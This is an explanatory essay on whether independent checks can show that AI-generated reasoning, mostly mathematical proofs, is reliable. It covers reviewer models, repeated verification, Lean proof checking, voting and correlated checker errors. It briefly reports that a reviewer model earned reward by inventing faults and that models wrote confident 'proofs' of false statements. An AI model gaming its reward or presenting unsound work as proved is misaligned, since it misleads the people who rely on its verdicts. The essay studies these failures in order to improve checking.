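# Whether Independent Checking Can Establish That AI Reasoning Is Reliable

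## What it means to check a piece of reasoning

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, software, scientific papers and policy analyses, usually with an argument attached. Checking such an argument means examining it and then accepting or rejecting it. A checker is any person, model or program that checks reasoning produced by another. Much of the research on checkers uses mathematics, where experts mostly agree on what counts as a mistake. Language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) now produce more mathematics than experts can read.

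When a checker accepts an AI system's output, people tend to conclude that the answer is correct, that the reasoning behind it is sound, or that the system is reliable. These are different claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

### Answer, reasoning and system

A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 crosses out both 6s and writes 1/4. The answer is correct, but the reasoning is wrong because crossing out a shared digit is not the same as dividing by a common factor. The same move turns 13/39, which equals 1/3, into 1/9. Leaving out zeros, there are 360 fractions below 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator in which the numerator's last digit matches the denominator's first. The trick gives the right value for four of them (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), or about 1%. A teacher who checks only the final answer will not notice the faulty method, and would give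 the pupil full marks on a test made up of those four fractions.

Language models can reach right answers through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer, and the reasoning as correct only if every step followed from the problem statement and the steps before it. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read solutions by two models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the students found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those, just under half. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models got 13 answers right but produced no sound solutions. An earlier analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues, reported in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under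 Minimal Formalism* (2026), found that when OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer to an olympiad problem, its full solution was sound 12.5% of the time.

Those figures are out of date for current models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, reports that GPT-5.5 reaches 97% on two contests that score only final answers, and that the top models also do well on hard contests that require proofs. But the gap has not closed. When the platform's testers gave models false statements to prove, the models mostly produced supposed proofs without pointing out that the statements were false.

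If every step of the reasoning follows from the problem as stated, the answer is correct for that problem. However, a correct answer does not show that the steps are valid. A flawed argument leaves its conclusion unproved, but the conclusion may still be true.

Correctness and soundness are also less clear-cut than they look. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems that a public database listed as open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human graders judged 63 of its solutions technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a reading of the wording that missed his intent and often made the problem trivial. A solution can be correct only for a particular question, and someone has to specify that question. Graders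 also disagreed about soundness. Of the five mathematicians who graded one of the proofs, four accepted it and one rejected it over a deduction that the model had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it.

Reliability is a property of a system or method, not of a single answer. A method's reliability is how often it gives correct results over a stated range of problems, and the range matters, as the fraction trick shows. Drawing on safety-critical engineering, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency (whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change), and predictability (whether its confidence matches its accuracy). The paper also argues that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. A verdict on a single answer can't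 establish any of these properties. That takes a record over many problems and some reason to think that the next problem resembles them.

### The kinds of check

In human peer review, specialists read the argument and report what they find. Peer review doesn't guarantee that a paper is free of errors, as the mathematician Tim Gehrunger points out in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Many of his colleagues now also run their drafts through an AI model before posting them.

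A model used in that way is a reviewer model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one to read a problem and a proof, list the faults, and give a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. They noticed that because training rewarded the model for matching the experts' score, it could earn full reward on a faulty proof while inventing faults that weren't there. They therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real. As rated by that second model, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The scores the reviewer gave to proofs were no more accurate than before, so checking those scores alone would not have revealed the improvement.

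Repeated verification means running several checks on the same reasoning and combining the verdicts. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept revising candidate proofs until one passed all 64 checks or they had completed 16 rounds. The same model wrote the proofs and did all the checking.

In formal proof checking, a person or a model writes both a claim and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this older, hyper-literal style of computation with the fuzzy, statistical workings of a modern AI model. The kernel's result applies to the formal statement (the claim as written in the proof assistant's language), which may differ from the claim that someone had in mind.

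Testing against the world means checking the result without examining the argument, by running the program, doing the experiment, or waiting to see whether the forecast comes true. It gives direct evidence about the answer but only weak evidence about the reasoning.

### How a checker goes wrong

A checker's miss rate is the share of faulty reasoning that it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound reasoning that it rejects. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which researchers use in conflicting ways. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect verifiers, uses "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the checker accepted. Guo and colleagues use "positive" for a solution judged incorrect, so their false positive is a false alarm.

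A checker's miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, means little without its false rejection rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, because a checker that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. *Checking the Checkers* cites one reviewer model that missed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, missed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting text, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the model's miss rate could be higher on natural errors.

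When there are several checkers, their separate error rates are not enough to show how reliable they are together. Checkers make independent errors when one checker missing a wrong answer doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Suppose Ann and Ben each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, Ben will still catch 80% of the wrong answers that Ann missed. If they tend to make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or because some mistakes are hard for anyone to see, he may catch hardly any.

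Checkers are independent in this sense if they tend to make different mistakes, whoever employs them. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the same gold-medal score at the IMO. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while DeepMind's score was officially certified. An official grader may have less reason to be generous, but can still overlook the same subtle gap as other graders.

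### A worked example

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. A checker accepts 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the correct ones. It therefore accepts 720 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so 5.3% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the original answers.

If the problems get much harder, the same checker might receive 1,000 answers of which only 200 are correct. It would accept 180 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, so nearly half of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

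| | 800 of 1,000 correct | 200 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 720 | 180 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 160 |
| Correct answers rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 160 | 640 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5.3% | 47.1% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 88% | 82% |

The checker's error rates are the same in both columns, and its overall accuracy drops by only six points. What changed is the supply. Write p for the share of answers that are correct, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

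share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)m / [(1 − p)m + p(1 − f)]

When a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5, whatever they were before. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour become 18 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 against become 9 to 8 in favour, which is little better than a coin toss. The rates measured on MATH-500 are worse. With a miss rate of 33.6% and a false alarm rate of 16.2%, about 9% of accepted answers would be wrong if the starting odds were 4 to 1 in favour, and about 62% if they were 4 to 1 against.

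*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a real case of this problem. GPT-5 graded 48 candidate proofs, written by a weaker model, for two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, so its accuracy was 85% and its miss rate was lower than that of the imaginary checker above. But all seven proofs it accepted were wrong, because there were no correct proofs to accept.

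The Erdős project fits the same pattern. Aletheia has a built-in AI verifier, and 212 of its 700 responses passed as potentially correct. Feng and colleagues' graders reached a firm verdict on 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The checker in the worked example would have the same share of wrong answers among those it accepted if only about 9% of the answers reaching it were correct. The comparison is loose because the published counts cover only responses that had already passed, so neither of the verifier's error rates can be calculated from them. It still illustrates the practical difficulty that nobody knows p in advance on open problems.

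The example holds the miss rate at 20% while the share of correct answers falls sharply, which is an important simplification. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that real checkers' error rates change with the problem. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates at which a pool of reviewer models accepted correct and wrong answers both varied with the difficulty of the question. A model that judged software fixes was more lenient on the easy ones, and forecasts of how well the checking would work improved when they let its error rates vary from one fix to the next, with the forecast error falling from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points. So a miss rate measured on one set of problems is an unreliable guide to another, even before accounting for the change in p.

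### Why the question matters now, and four answers to it

By late 2026, AI was producing more reasoning than qualified people could read. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, claiming progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error that broke the argument in one and a construction the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for any human to read through. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the OpenAI release industrial pollution. They have argued since the 1970s that a theorem deserves belief only as people read, criticise and absorb it, and human attention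 for that work is limited. Feng and colleagues are much more hopeful about AI mathematics, but they used an AI verifier to filter the Erdős solutions because their team could not have read them all.

People disagree about what checking can establish. Some hold that enough independent checks, even if each is imperfect, can make an undetected error as unlikely as anyone needs. Others argue that checkers share errors, so a tenth check may add very little to the first few. Advocates of formal proof checking hold that only a proof assistant can settle whether a piece of reasoning is correct. Sceptics, drawing on the theory of knowledge, hold that no check can fully justify trust in a method, because the justification eventually relies on that method or on another that needs justifying just as much.

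## The case for repeated independent checks

The argument for repeated independent checks is older than AI and rests on simple probability. Several mediocre checkers can together be highly reliable if their errors are independent.

### Multiplying miss rates

Take Ann and Ben again, who each miss 20% of wrong answers. The chance that both accept a wrong answer is the chance that Ann accepts it, times the chance that Ben accepts it given that Ann did. If their errors are independent, this is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. For n independent checkers with the same miss rate m, the chance that all of them accept a wrong answer is mⁿ. A correct answer also has to get past everyone, and with a false alarm rate of f it does so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So if all n must accept:

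share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)mⁿ / [(1 − p)mⁿ + p(1 − f)ⁿ]

In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 answers were correct, and the checker missed 20% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. If three independent checkers with these error rates must all accept an answer, they accept 1.6 wrong answers and 583 correct ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 5.3% with one checker to 0.27% with three. However, the number of correct answers rejected rises from 80 to 217.

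A majority rule is gentler on correct answers. If two acceptances out of three are enough, 778 correct answers pass, but so do 20.8 wrong ones. With more checkers, both kinds of error can fall together:

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted (of 200) | Correct answers accepted (of 800) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Three checkers, all must accept | 1.6 | 583 | 0.27% |
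| Three checkers, majority | 20.8 | 778 | 2.6% |
| Five checkers, at least four must accept | 1.3 | 735 | 0.18% |
| Eleven checkers, majority | 2.3 | 799.8 | 0.29% |

Eleven checkers deciding by majority vote accept about as small a share of wrong answers as three who must all agree, and they reject almost no correct ones.

Repeated checks also help with hard questions. Three independent acceptances multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 91, compared with 4.5 for one. In the harder batch, where only 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, requiring all three checkers to accept cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 47% to 4.2%.

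### Condorcet's theorem and von Neumann's machines

The best-known result of this kind is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and 98% with 101.

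The limiting part of the theorem holds because the share of correct votes in a large group of independent voters is usually close to p, so most votes are correct if p is above one half. For the same reason, the majority in a large group is probably wrong if each member is right less than half the time. With p at 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

The most useful version of the jury theorem for checkers is the conditional one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). It requires voters to be independent, and right more than half the time, given each possible state of the facts. A checker must therefore be right more than half the time on faulty reasoning and also on sound reasoning. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but catches no errors, and a hundred copies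 of it would catch none either. Whether real voters ever meet both conditions is disputed. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies competence and independence together.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann applied the idea to machines, to work out how a computer could function when each of its parts sometimes fails. He proposed building three copies of the machine, giving them the same input, and taking the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. At η = 20%, this is 10.4%, the same as the miss rate of the three-checker majority in the table.

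Von Neumann also allowed for failures in the part that takes the vote. If it fails with probability ε, the error of the whole becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

and repeating the construction gives one of two outcomes. When ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards one half, and the output ends up carrying no information. When ε is smaller, the error settles slightly above ε, at about 10% for parts that fail 8% of the time. Von Neumann then got below that floor by sending each signal along a large bundle of lines instead of one, which made the final error as small as he liked. His simplest assumption was that parts fail independently, and he called the alternative, in which failures depend on one another, a good deal more realistic.

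The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanked for discussions on the subject, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he and a colleague tried to show that a reliable computer could be built from units that were right barely more than half the time. With AI checkers, the vote-counting problem mostly disappears because ordinary code can count the verdicts. The problem returns when a model reads several reviews and decides what they conclude overall.

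### How developers do this with models

The simplest method is majority voting over sampled answers, which needs no separate checker. A developer asks one model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output so that the runs differ, and returns the most common final answer. This works for questions with a short answer, such as a number, but not for proofs, because two sound proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a survey of such methods by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), reports that the gains also level off quickly and that voting can make results worse on hard tasks. Condorcet's theorem gives reason to expect the worse results, because if a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

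Another method is to generate many attempts and have a checker choose one. The checker can score them all and return the best, or examine them one at a time and return the first it accepts. Scoring always returns an attempt, even when every attempt is wrong, as with the 48 faulty olympiad proofs that GPT-5 graded. The second approach returns nothing if the checker rejects every attempt.

A third method uses the checker's objections to improve the work. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built an influential example from prompts alone, with no extra training. One model plays every part:

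1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens of reasoning on the draft, so this step in effect gives it a second allowance.
3. Under a separate set of instructions, it goes through the solution line by line as a grader and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the support is thin. The grader must not fix anything.
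4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution in light of the report and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times out of five. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

The five passes apply the product rule. If each pass had the 20% miss rate of the earlier example and the passes were independent, a faulty solution would get through one time in 3,125. A sound solution would pass all five only 59% of the time, but rejected work goes through the loop again, so a false alarm usually delays a sound solution rather than eliminating it.

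Huang and Yang report that the pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model. When MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its own best, the models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. With the pipeline, all three failed on problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile in the puzzle must lie on one side or the other of certain uncovered squares.

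The improvement is large, but it is hard to say how much came from checking. The pipeline also gave the models more room to reason, and Huang and Yang ran it repeatedly until it produced a solution. Their evidence for the IMO result is the full proofs, which they published. There is better evidence from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, where MathArena ran the published code itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline.

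Huang and Yang observed over long use that their grader seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it was wrong. They thought that a few more runs would very likely catch any critical errors it missed. This assumes that repeated runs of one model miss errors independently of each other. They also suggested using several different models, since one may catch an error that another misses.

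Later systems kept the loop but changed the checks. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training the Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, groups its pipeline with DeepSeekMath-V2 and Aletheia. Aletheia has separate parts for generating, verifying and revising. *QED* (2026), a system for open problems, divides checking into six phases. The first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem word by word, and fails the proof for any discrepancy. The system checks the steps in detail only after the proof has passed the earlier phases. If a proof fails, the system chooses whether to revise the proof, revise the plan behind it, or start again with a new plan.

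Others use a proof assistant. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives a model one attempt at a Lean proof and up to three repairs, each time passing back Lean's error messages and the goals still unproved. If the repairs run out, the system still answers based on its reasoning so far, so its answers are not always verified. *Magenta* (2026) requires the formal proof to pass Lean's check, and also requires a model to compare it with the informal proof and judge that it covers everything in the informal one.

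### When checking is easier than producing

All these methods assume that a model can recognise good work that it can't reliably produce. In some cases this is plainly true. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order means testing 23 of them, up to 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplying the factors is still quick, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to find them in a reasonable time.

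The factorisation is easy to check because a short calculation on the answer itself verifies all of it. Some olympiad problems can be partly checked this way. *ComBench* (2026), a test of combinatorics, includes problems that ask for an object with certain properties, such as an arrangement of points. A short program checks whether the model's object has those properties. Graders with a marking guide assess the proof, which might have to show that no better arrangement exists. Human reviewers also have to confirm that the request for an object matches the original problem, so even the program's check depends on someone reading the problem correctly.

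Individual lines of algebra are also quick to check. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that picks out equations in a model's working as it appears. The program evaluates both sides of each equation numerically, which takes about 25 milliseconds, and if they differ, it flags the line to the model as wrong. On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of three small open models by 1.4, 3.0 and 5.6 percentage points. The program can't detect a misread problem, a hopeless strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise, and it skips errors written in prose.

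A long informal proof is much harder to check. Such proofs leave out steps that a competent reader can fill in, so checking one means producing those steps. If the missing step is the difficult part of the proof, the checker faces much the same task as the author. The standard is also unclear in borderline cases. Huang and Yang admit that a minor justification gap may not be well defined, because one reader may see a gap where another sees a concise argument. The mathematicians who split four to one over "standard comparison theorems" had the same trouble.

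False alarms also become more likely as a proof gets longer. A checker that wrongly objects to only 0.5% of sound steps, independently from one step to the next, would pass a sound 200-step proof only 37% of the time. Loosening the standard would let more sound proofs pass, but also more faulty ones. So the advantage of checking over producing depends on the form of the work, and is smallest for the long arguments in ordinary language that people find most tiring to read.

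### The retry objection

Stroebl and colleagues' main argument is a warning about what happens when a system keeps trying until a checker says yes. Say a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but misses 5% of wrong ones. On each try there is a 1% chance of an accepted correct answer and a 4.95% chance (99% × 5%) of an accepted wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

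4.95 / (4.95 + 1) = 83%

An accepted answer has an 83% chance of being wrong, however many tries the system is allowed, because each try is an independent draw with the same odds and the process stops at the first acceptance. More tries only make it more likely that the system will return something. After 100 tries, the chance of having no accepted answer is about 0.2%.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks. They used a modest number of tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set to decide whether a program was correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the checker's tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited retries still couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

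Retrying did worse in practice than the simple calculation implies. The calculation covers a single problem, but a real batch mixes easy and hard ones. The easy problems get a correct answer within a few tries, so the later tries all go to hard problems, where accepted answers are more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of accepting a wrong program as four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared. When they counted the harm as high enough, the best number was zero. The models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

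The objection does not defeat repeated checking, though, because trying again and checking again are different things. A new attempt leaves the odds of a correct acceptance where they were. Another independent check of the same attempt improves them, in this case by a factor of 20 each time:

| Independent checks each attempt must pass | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
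| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.2% |

A checker that missed only 0.1% of wrong answers would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 9% in a single check. Repeated checks can also lower this share, which is the argument for Huang and Yang's five passes and the 64 in DeepSeekMath-V2. But the extra checks help only if they can reach a different verdict. Rerunning the same tests on the same program normally gives the same result, and a reviewer model may overlook the same faults on every run.

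A good repair makes the next attempt more likely to be correct, which a blind retry does not. But the model is revising its work in response to one checker's criticisms. Huang and Yang encourage the model to reword passages where its assessment differs from the checker's, to avoid misunderstanding. Rewording helps correct proofs pass, but it could also make a faulty proof more persuasive without fixing it. A final check by a checker that had no part in the revisions would be a useful safeguard.

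### When a model rechecks its own work

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, also check their own work without an outside loop prompting them to. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often these checks make a difference. They collected the written reasoning of four open models on four sets of competition problems and had GPT-5 label each step. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result rather than changing strategy. About 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

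*First Try Matters* (2025) found the same pattern at a later stage. After a model had reached a candidate answer, most of its further reflection reaffirmed that answer. Both works also found more reflection on easier problems than on harder ones, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want.

These figures of 85–95% are the share of rechecks that confirmed the earlier result, not the share of errors that the rechecks missed. If most of a model's intermediate results are right, even a perfect recheck will mostly confirm them. Suppose a model rechecks 1,000 results and corrects 90. If 100 were wrong to begin with, it caught 90% of the errors. If 400 were wrong, it caught fewer than a quarter. The confirmation rate is 91% either way, and *First Try Matters* explicitly counts a reaffirmed wrong answer as a confirmation.

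Long and colleagues provide more direct evidence that many rechecks are wasted. They built a system that looks up how similar rechecks turned out in the past and tells the model to move on when those rechecks rarely found anything. This cut the amount of text the models produced by up to 20.3%, and accuracy stayed about the same. The system removed only the rechecks that seemed least promising, so the result doesn't show that the remaining ones were useless.

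Training can make self-checking more productive. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models to alternate between solving a problem and judging the solution, stopping only when they judged a solution correct. The smaller model gained 8.8 percentage points on MATH-500 and the larger one 11.6. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, which has 30 problems, they gained 3.3 and 6.7 points, equivalent to one and two more correct answers. The training used an answer key to reward both correct solutions and correct judgements, so some of the gain may come from better solving.

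Models can sometimes fix errors they failed to notice. In an experiment by Elimelech and colleagues, an outside program pointed only to the wrong line, without hinting at the right answer. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among answers containing an error the program could detect.

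## The case that checkers share their errors

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who doubts a report in the morning paper and buys more copies to check it. The copies would all agree even if the report were false. A different paper would be a better check, unless both papers took the story from the same news agency.

Three mediocre checkers let through only 1.6 wrong answers out of 200 if their errors are independent. People who doubt the value of repeated checks think that AI checkers, and often human ones, tend to make the same errors because they rely on the same sources.

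### Why separate checkers fail together

In the 1980s, engineers worked out the mathematics of shared errors in software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. Engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes, so that the chance of a joint failure would be the product of the separate chances. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that writing the versions separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

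Their argument carries over to checkers. Take all the checkers of some kind, such as mathematicians with similar training or runs of one model. For any given error, let θ be the share of those checkers who would miss it. An obvious slip might have a θ of 0.01 and a subtle gap a θ of 0.9. If k checkers drawn at random work without contact, they all miss that error with probability θᵏ. Averaging over errors gives

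chance that all k checkers miss an error = E[θᵏ]

where E stands for the average. Someone who assumes independence averages first and multiplies afterwards, which gives (E[θ])ᵏ. With two or more checkers, the results match only if every error is equally hard to spot. Otherwise E[θᵏ] is always larger. For two checkers, the difference is the variance of θ:

E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

For more than two, the inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the curve θᵏ bends upwards.

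Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The difference arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

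Keeping checkers apart is therefore not enough to make their errors independent, and neither is a low failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on what share of programs fail on each input, so they made up a plausible case in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the varying difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes 17 versions.

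### The worked example with shared errors

Suppose that 20 of the 200 wrong answers in the same batch of 1,000 contain an error that no checker of this kind can detect. To keep its overall miss rate at 20%, each checker must miss one ninth of the other 180, or 20 answers. Each checker still accepts 40 wrong answers, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal these shared errors.

If three checkers must all accept an answer, the number of wrong answers that pass is

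20 + 180 × (1/9)³ = 20.2

instead of 1.6. Since 583 correct answers also pass, 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 12 times the share under independence.

| Rule | Wrong share, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, 20 errors invisible | Wrong share, 20 errors invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5.3% | 40 | 5.3% |
| Three checkers, all must accept | 0.27% | 20.2 | 3.4% |
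| Three checkers, majority | 2.6% | 26.2 | 3.3% |
| Five checkers, at least four must accept | 0.18% | 20.1 | 2.7% |
| Eleven checkers, majority | 0.29% | 20.1 | 2.5% |

Adding more checkers cannot remove the last 20 wrong answers, and it can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When every checker must accept an answer, each new checker rejects a tenth of the remaining correct answers but none of the errors that all checkers miss. With ten checkers, 6.7% of accepted answers are wrong, which is more than with one.

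Majority voting avoids most of that loss, but if most checkers miss a certain error, a larger panel is more likely to accept it. This is the jury theorem in reverse. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which reliability was highest with seven versions and fell when more were added.

In the example with invisible errors, Ben misses 20% of all errors but 56% of those that Ann missed. A third checker misses 91% of the errors that got past both. A second checker can therefore be well worth adding even if a tenth would find almost no further errors.

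### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

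Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number would have been about 126. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Some of these shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The shared faults involved versions from both universities, so common teaching was not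 an obvious cause. The programmers gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. The experiment still started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their critics at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that students had written the programs as a class project, by a casual process and with too little testing. They pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

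Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults leaves out other causes of joint failure. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program, but that the same inputs triggered. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also reported that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and rejected independence too. This is only one side's account, but the NASA-led replication is hard to dismiss because a critic took part in it.

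The critics argued that a vote goes wrong only if the faulty versions produce the same wrong output. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority, and someone can investigate. This is a fair point about programs with complicated outputs, but it does not apply to checkers that only accept or reject, because any two checkers that miss an error give the same verdict.

In the experiment, voting still failed far less often than a single program, but far more often than the theory had predicted. In figures Knight and Leveson gave later, the average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, and a vote among three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also accept that writing several versions improves reliability,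 but they treat independence as untenable and find no agreement on how large the improvement is.

Cost kept N-version programming mostly within safety-critical engineering. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

### Deliberately different methods

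Eckhardt and Lee's result has a way out. Their checkers all come from one population and therefore tend to find the same errors hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied what happens when someone forces the differences. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it, the original model gives each team a free hand, while in the later one a higher authority imposes different ways of working. Each method then has its own θ, and the chance that one checker using method A and one using method B both miss an error is

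E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A to catch are also hard for B. But it can be negative, and then the pair does better than independent checkers would. Littlewood obtained the same result in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by extending a model of hardware failures.

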